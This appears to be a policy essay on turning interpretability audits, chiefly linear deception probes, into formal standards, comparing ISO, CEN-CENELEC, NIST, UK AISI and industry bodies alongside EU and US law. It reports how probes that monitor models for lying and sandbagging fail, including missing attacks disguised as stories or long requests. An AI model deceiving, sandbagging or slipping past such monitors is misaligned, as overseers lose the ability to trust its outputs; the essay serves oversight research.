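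The effect can be extreme, and a design that handles one kind of shift well may do little for another. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the simple averaging probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short requests and 99.1% in very long ones. The design they selected for further tests missed 8.6% in short requests and 3.0% in very long ones, even though they had trained it only on short requests. But it missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories.

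Updates to the language model are easier to deal with. Duan found that realigning the activations after an update can repair probes that fine-tuning has made less accurate, without new labelled examples. This restored the probe in all 111 failing cases where Duan tried it. None of these cases involved a deception probe, and realignment does not correct for new kinds of lie.

An audit procedure could require the analyst to name the kinds of lie in the test set, report the error rates for each, and include at least one kind that was absent from training. Certifying that "this probe detects deception" would be too broad. With separate results for each kind of lie, an auditor would know that a probe with an AUROC of 0.61 on sandbagging can't rule out sandbagging in a model.

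### What guidelines do researchers propose?

Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop guidelines now, through public discussion on a shared reviewing platform. They ask for minimum requirements that can be revised, and say nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

Their examples are fairly specific. After training a probe, an analyst should run a causal intervention. For a sparse autoencoder, the analyst should run an intervention that checks for absorption as well as the recall test, and confirm that the latent recurs across several training runs. Anyone who uses automatic labels should compare them with those from a random model. For every method, Lan and colleagues recommend testing on new kinds of data, using random samples instead of chosen examples, and reporting the failures. Where possible, the analyst should first try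 the method on a model whose mechanism is known. InterpBench is a collection of 86 such models.

The 2026 experiments support most of this list. Recurrence distinguished trained models from random ones, and tests on new data revealed weak probes. The advice on interventions is not enough on its own, because Korznikov and colleagues' restricted dictionaries passed a causal test. An analyst should also compare a latent's effect with that of random or restricted directions, as in the causal test described under TS 6254.

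Lan and colleagues also work through an invented audit of a study on a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors check the data, the altered prompts and the baselines, and reproduce the main results. They notice, however, that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they compare the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several supposedly important components turn out to have no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the study's main claim. The metric was also the most influential choice in Mahale's experiment, so a circuit-discovery procedure should at least name the metric and require results from a second one.

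### Is it too early?

Lan and colleagues answer five objections to their plan:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Practical success is enough | "Success" needs a definition, and a benchmark may leave out cases that matter in real use |
| Standards restrict research, so researchers won't adopt them | Keep the guidelines few, justify each one and remove any that prove arbitrary |
| Good practice is too hard to define | Require a minimum, and state the uncertainty when an analyst can't run a check |
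| The field is too young | Begin with drafts and debate, because a larger field will be harder to organise |
| Techniques change too fast | General approaches last even when particular techniques don't |

The strongest example in favor of relying on practical success is Google, which put probes for cyberattack requests into Gemini without waiting for a standard. But the work behind those probes also shows the limits of this approach. A developer who tested the simple averaging probe only on short requests would have thought it fairly successful, but it would have missed almost every attack in a very long request. Practical success is also harder to observe in an audit for deception, because a lie that the probe misses may never be discovered.

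The worry about restricting research is justified if a rule fixes the design of the tool. A rule that prescribed the averaging probe would have ruled out the designs that solved the problem with long requests. A rule about testing could require a threshold set in advance, secret test data and separate results for each kind of lie without restricting the design. If an audit body wants two laboratories to run an identical probe, it could approve one version for a fixed period while researchers remain free to build a better one.

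Good practice is hard to define, but Mahale's rule shows that a committee can measure disagreement without first deciding who is right. The committee would still have to choose the tolerance based on how much harm a wrong finding could do.

The last two objections apply more to some tools than to others. Linear probes date from at least 2016 and have changed little in their basic form. Sparse autoencoders for language models have gone through several designs since 2023, and the newer ones capture more of the activations but give less repeatable results. Lan and colleagues name activation patching, steering and circuit discovery as approaches that will last. But Mahale found much disagreement in circuit discovery, so a method can last for years without being ready for a fixed procedure.

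For sparse autoencoders and circuits, the evidence favours the objectors on settings, because no committee could give a good reason today for prescribing one dictionary width or one way of disabling connections. On checks, it favours Lan and colleagues. A committee could already require several seeds, a random control and a recall test, because these apply to every current design of autoencoder.

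For probes, a committee could go further and fix the transcripts, the threshold rule, the minimum number of honest examples and the form of the report. It should treat the training examples as provisional and set a date for reviewing them. A procedure written in May 2026 might well have required training a new probe every time the model was fine-tuned, but in June, Duan's results suggested that a repair that takes much less work may be enough.

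## Who could write such a procedure, and what would give it force?

The researchers who know most about running probes can't make anyone follow a procedure, and the committees whose documents carry legal weight seem to have little experience with the tools. The most promising arrangement is for a government institute or a few laboratories to test a protocol, and for a standards committee to then adopt it. In the meantime, an auditor could require a developer by contract to follow a procedure, or a developer could commit to one in its published safety framework. EU law could give a procedure more legal weight, but probably not before the 2030s.

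### The candidates

The table compares the possible authors. Access to a model's weights (the numbers set during training) matters because an analyst needs either the weights or the developer's help to record activations.

| Candidate | Technical staff | Access to weights | Speed and openness | Standing in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Experts from national standards bodies | None of its own | Years, with votes by national bodies | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts the text |
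| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts from European national bodies | None of its own | Years, with public consultation | Can support a legal presumption under the EU AI Act |
| IEEE | Volunteers from companies and universities | None of its own | Years, though individuals can join many working groups | Voluntary |
| NIST and CAISI | Government measurement scientists and model testers | Open models, and others by agreement | Months for a draft, with public comment | Voluntary |
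| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers, some of whom train probes | Open models, and others by agreement | Possibly months, with no vote | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Staff of large AI developers | Members own the weights | Possibly months, mainly among members | Voluntary, but could count as industry best practice |
| MLCommons | Engineers who build benchmarks | Mainly open models | Months or years, mainly among members | Voluntary, but could count as industry best practice |
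| Research community | Many of the people who develop the tools | Mainly open models | Continuous and open | None of its own |

### International and European committees

SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, WG 3, is responsible for TS 6254, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC TS 6254* (2025). It would be the natural home for a procedure for probes. Under the ISO/IEC *Directives*, a new project would go roughly as follows:

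1. A national standards body, or another body with the right to propose work, submits a proposal with an outline or a draft.
2. The national bodies that participate in SC 42 vote on it. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and in a committee of this size at least five national bodies have to commit to working on it.
3. Experts in the working group write drafts, and the national bodies comment on them.
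4. The national bodies vote on the final text. An International Standard also has to go through a public enquiry.

Each country has one vote, so a company or researcher has to work through a national committee. BSI's web page *PD ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025) lists the UK committee as ART/1 and includes instructions for sending comments. ISO's usual schedules allow a project up to three years, but TS 6254 took about four and a half.

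SC 42 could also revise TS 6254. ISO normally reviews a Technical Specification within three years, so this one should be reviewed by September 2028. The national bodies can keep it, revise it, convert it into an International Standard or withdraw it. They could use the review to propose an annex on probes, but they would first have to widen the specification's scope, which doesn't cover prescribing how to run a method.

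In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run a joint AI committee called JTC 21. About 200 people registered for its November 2025 meeting, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But Lauriane Aufrant, a researcher at the French institute Inria who leads standards work on language technology, has warned that JTC 21 had too few experts for everything the European Commission had requested. Aufrant also reports that small firms are under-represented. Part of Aufrant's work supports the appropriate use of explainability methods to protect human agency, which is a much broader subject than reading activations.

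The European Ombudsman has handled a complaint from a group that had asked the Commission about the transparency rules and the mix of experts on JTC 21. The committee has set up a task group to make participation more inclusive, according to slides published by the Council of the European Union.

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the process for some late AI standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry is favourable, and deal with the comments in the next edition. They call this exceptional and temporary. It would be a poor way to handle a procedure for probes, because if a commenter found that the text wrongly set the threshold on tokens instead of whole answers, auditors would have to use that rule until the next edition.

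Researchers can participate more directly at IEEE, because individuals can join many of its working groups without going through a national committee. IEEE normally gives a project four years. At least 75% of the balloting group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote for or against must approve the text. The IEEE project most likely to affect probes is P2976, an unfinished standard on what makes a system explainable. A rule about the evidence an explanation needs would fit that subject well, but instructions for training a probe probably wouldn't and would need a separate project.

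### Government institutes

NIST already writes drafts for SC 42 and has the experience to write a measurement procedure. It can also act quickly, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance based on a benchmark draft from NIST's CAISI within about six months. But in its outline for a testing standard, NIST rules out technical instructions as premature. The interpretability programme in the US government's AI Action Plan, which CAISI would support, could produce a protocol.

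The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has researchers who work directly on probes. Three of them, Cooney, Africa and Irving, ran the lie-detection study that found the mismatch between a published threshold rule and its code. To find it, they had to rebuild another team's probe from a paper and a code release. Rebuilding a probe this way is good preparation for writing a procedure, because it shows which necessary instructions are missing.

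The institute also belongs to the International Network, through which a protocol could reach other governments. The Network would first have to widen its guidance, which excludes a model's propensities and therefore lying. Neither body can order a developer to use a protocol. The institute tests unreleased models because developers agree to it, and a developer might let it converse with a model but refuse access to the model's activations.

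### Industry bodies

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, could test a procedure on the strongest closed models, which most outside researchers can't do. One member, Google, has already built probes for Gemini, and its engineers learned a lot about how probes fail on long requests. The Forum might not produce a shared protocol, but its members would have less trouble than a public committee getting the technical details right.

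But they would be writing a test for their own products. Suppose a probe catches 80 of 100 lies at a threshold that flags 5% of honest answers, and 50 at a threshold that flags 1%. A developer has a legitimate reason to prefer the second threshold, which is to avoid false alarms, but that threshold also makes the developer's model look more honest. Outsiders would therefore need to set the pass mark for any procedure from the Forum.

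MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, is best known for its benchmarks of computing speed. It also runs AILuminate, which grades chatbots' responses to hazardous prompts. Both measure a system's behaviour without examining its internals. MLCommons might be more useful keeping a secret test set than writing the whole procedure. An analyst would submit a finished probe and threshold, and MLCommons would test them on lies the analyst had never seen.

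### A living document from researchers

Lan and colleagues want the research community to write the guidelines, on a public platform that doesn't yet exist. The platform would store experiments, including failed replications and results too small for a paper, and researchers would use its forums to debate proposed rules. They describe the process in three stages:

1. Someone opens a page for a proposed guideline, such as "use test X", and links to the evidence for it.
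2. Other researchers add supporting results or point out flaws. One of them might show that the study behind test X used a faulty metric.
3. An audit body consults the page when it chooses its rules, and follows later changes there.

The platform would also record which claims depend on which results. If a result turned out to be wrong, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that relied on it. This would help a laboratory that had copied the 2025 probe's code and might never read the later study that found the threshold mismatch.

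Researchers now get little credit for replication, so Lan and colleagues would give each user a public record of reviews and partial contributions. To limit spam and unqualified voting, readers could choose to see only input from verified experts, or a vote could count only if the voter gave a reason that a language model judged logical. I would leave out the second option, because a language model that misunderstood a statistical objection could change the outcome of a vote on a rule meant for auditing language models.

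Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a set of minimum reporting rules that biologists published in 2001 for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. MIAME began as a proposal from researchers, and journals gave it force by making authors comply before publication. Machine learning conferences could do the same for probes. Getting companies to comply would be harder, since they can sell a model without publishing a paper about it.

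The platform is still a proposal and has no users. Lan and colleagues plan surveys and workshops to test the idea. They acknowledge that they haven't settled who would govern the guidelines, how regulators could enforce them, or how anyone would check claims about the largest models.

### What EU law asks for

The EU AI Act already requires some providers to explain their systems. Its Annex IV lists what the technical documentation for a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must contain. According to two items that Mahale quotes, the provider must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess what technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs.

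Under Article 86(1), people affected by certain automated decisions have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale wrote separate versions of the circuit-discovery claim for an overseer and for an affected person. The simplest version for the affected person could take only two forms, but two analysts using different settings would still give different ones 39.5% of the time.

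None of these provisions mentions probes or sparse autoencoders. A provider can describe a system's general logic with a diagram and a few pages of text. If the provider includes a probe result, the authority reading it must judge the probe's quality without a common standard.

A harmonised standard could change that. This is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or a third body, ETSI, adopts at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after publication, the Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

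If a harmonised standard specified how to test a probe that monitors a hiring system for false statements about applicants, a provider who followed it would be presumed to meet whatever requirement the standard covered. An authority that disagreed would have to show why. A provider who used another method could still comply, but would have to show this without the presumption.

Companies therefore have a strong reason to follow harmonised standards even though they are voluntary. In *European AI Standards*, a study based on interviews with 23 organisations, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) call these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Aufrant says that small firms can use a standard to avoid paying for expensive legal advice. The incentive is stronger for some products. Where existing product law lets a manufacturer avoid a third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards,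 the amended AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing.

EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, is far from a procedure for probes. It covers quality management, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. An auditor could use it to check that a provider has a process for testing, but the provider could document that process well and still rely on a bad probe.

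### The 2026 amendments

The Commission first requested standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

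By then, the EU had postponed the rules. In European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, the legislators give the "delayed availability of standards" as one of their reasons. The main requirements for high-risk systems now apply from:

- **2 December 2027** for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring
- **2 August 2028** for systems in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices

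The amendments also let smaller companies supply the Annex IV documentation on a simplified form, which assessors have to accept. The Commission still has to design the form. If the form requires only a short description of how the system works, many providers will have even less reason to include evidence from activations.

Another change could help auditors more. The European Union's final text makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office may order companies to "provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and may appoint independent auditors. If a company refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. In principle, the Office could appoint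 an auditor who uses a probe, even without a standard. The company could then dispute the auditor's choice of layer, training data and threshold, and a published procedure would help settle the argument.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security is for the few developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

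The chapter calls on developers to do more than run behavioural tests of safety. Its examples of safety measures include emerging techniques for making a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, more transparent. This is interpretability in the broad sense, but it concerns text that the model produces, whereas a probe reads the activations behind that text. A developer could therefore meet that part of the code without training a probe.

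External evaluations are a more practical place to use probes. According to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign the chapter must have independent external evaluators test their models. They can claim an exemption if the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. An evaluator with enough access could include a deception probe in the tests. If evaluators followed a recognised procedure, the AI Office could compare their results across companies.

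The code has less legal effect than a harmonised standard. Under the 2026 amendments, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The Commission must now publish that assessment. But a code is easier to change than a European standard, so a reference to a probe procedure might appear in the code first.

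### What US state laws ask for

California's SB 53 refers to standards but doesn't specify which ones. It requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a safety framework. According to the official summary in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

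The Governor of California (2025) summarised this as describing how the company *has incorporated* the standards. But under the law's own wording, a developer could describe its approach by writing that it had considered a standard on probes and decided against using it.

SB 53 has more force once a developer makes a promise, because a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a framework says, "We test every new model with version 2 of the probe procedure before release." If the developer releases a model without the test, the state can take it to court. If the framework says only, "We use interpretability where appropriate," the developer has committed to almost nothing. An auditor or investor who wants a binding commitment should therefore ask the developer to name the procedure and its version in the framework.

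New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, preferred the version that New York's legislature had passed because it required reasonable safety protocols and prohibited releases that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. In its current form, the law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers (2026). A recognised procedure could help a developer show that its framework was more than a list of intentions, but the duty to publish a framework doesn't require anyone to use a probe.

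Illinois will go further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Auditors will want methods they can defend if a client objects, so the law may increase demand for a procedure. But an auditor could still do the whole job with documents, interviews and behavioural tests.

California has also begun to regulate the auditors. SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says the organisations will need appropriate expertise. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

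An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a new state commission well placed to write the procedure. According to the California State Assembly, the commission would have published "standards, procedures, and criteria" for auditors, with a minimum level for legal compliance and a more advanced level for safety. The scheme that became law works under the state's Government Operations Agency instead. The agency could encourage verification organisations to agree on a procedure for probes, though this is speculation about how it will use its role.

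Congress could also give a federal agency this job. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that agencies should have the power to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results. That power would make the procedure enforceable, but the agency would still need a protocol that works.

### One route from a laboratory to the law

Suppose a laboratory publishes a protocol for a linear deception probe in January 2027. It could gain legal effect in Europe in five steps.

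The first step is to write the protocol. The laboratory releases the exact training instructions, the rule for choosing a layer, the code that sets the threshold, the saved test transcripts and the expected result of each control. This step could stall if the protocol works only on the models the laboratory chose.

**2. Other laboratories test it.** Five other teams first score the same transcripts with the finished probe and compare their verdicts on each one. They then train their own probes from the written instructions. Suppose that on 100 lies, the original team and four of the others catch between 70 and 75, but the remaining team catches 40. Either that team departed from the instructions or the instructions left something unspecified. The teams find the cause, correct the text and repeat the trial. This work earns little academic credit, so someone probably has to pay for it. Developers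 may also refuse to let outside teams record activations from their newest models.

**3. Consensus document.** A national body proposes the tested protocol to SC 42. The proposal fails if too few countries offer experts, or if enough countries agree with NIST that it is too early for technical instructions. Even if the proposal goes ahead, the national bodies might pass the text only after changing "shall" to "should" wherever they disagree, which would leave auditors with another guidance document instead of requirements.

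**4. JTC 21 could turn it into a European standard.** A Technical Specification can't serve as a harmonised standard, so JTC 21 would have to adopt a full European standard at the Commission's request. The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers high-risk systems. A test for lies in a hiring system might fit the request's requirements on accuracy or human oversight. A test of a general-purpose model's honesty would probably need a new request. This may be the most serious obstacle, because the researchers who want to use probes in safety cases mostly care about general-purpose models.

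**5. Citation in the Official Journal.** The Commission checks whether the standard meets the legal requirement before citing it. EN 18286 took legal effect about three months after it was adopted. The Commission might refuse to cite a standard for probes if it can't tell whether passing the test means a system is accurate enough to satisfy the law.

Past projects suggest a rough timeline. If the trials take a year, SC 42 could begin in January 2028 and, at the pace of TS 6254, publish in mid-2032. EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the Commission's first request to legal effect. At that pace, a European standard on probes would then take effect near the end of 2035. If JTC 21 started directly from the tested protocol in January 2028, the standard would take effect in mid-2031. The shorter route is better for a procedure that could go out of date, although countries outside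 Europe would have less say in the text.

A private contract could use the protocol as soon as the second step is complete. The auditor and the developer would name the version, agree on a pass mark and state who may see the probe beforehand. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, but audits under it would show whether the procedure works in practice before a committee makes it harder to change.

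### Formal standard or living document?

The main advantage of a formal standard is its fixed text. Two auditors who cite the same edition have the same rules, and a court can read those rules years later. National votes also make it hard for one company to control the outcome. A volunteer project can publish a fixed edition too, but it can't give itself a legal presumption or a place in a government's enforcement system.

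Lan and colleagues want guidelines to rest on public evidence instead of coming from "potentially corruptible authorities based on opaque reasons". The complaint to the Ombudsman about JTC 21 suggests that others share some of their concern. But an open platform could also be captured. A large developer could assign ten employees to argue for a lenient threshold, while an academic who objects might have only an hour a week to reply. The platform would need rules on conflicts of interest as well as a list of verified experts.

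The better argument for a living document is that it can be updated quickly. A committee that had finished its text in 2025 would have missed the 2026 results on training instructions and on repairing probes after fine-tuning. Editors of a community page could have added them within days. The drawback is that an auditor who tests one model in March and another in June might apply different rules without noticing.

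The procedure could be split between a formal standard and a community document. The standard would contain the rules least likely to change, such as those on transcripts, thresholds and error rates. The community document would contain the parts researchers are still improving, such as the training instructions, the probe design and the control data, and would come out in dated editions once or twice a year. Each audit report would name the edition used.

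This arrangement should work well for contracts and company frameworks, but it needs one more restriction for EU law. The Commission reviews a standard before citing it, and it could hardly approve a document that outsiders might rewrite the following month. The standard would have to name one edition of the community document, and JTC 21 would have to amend the standard to adopt a newer one.
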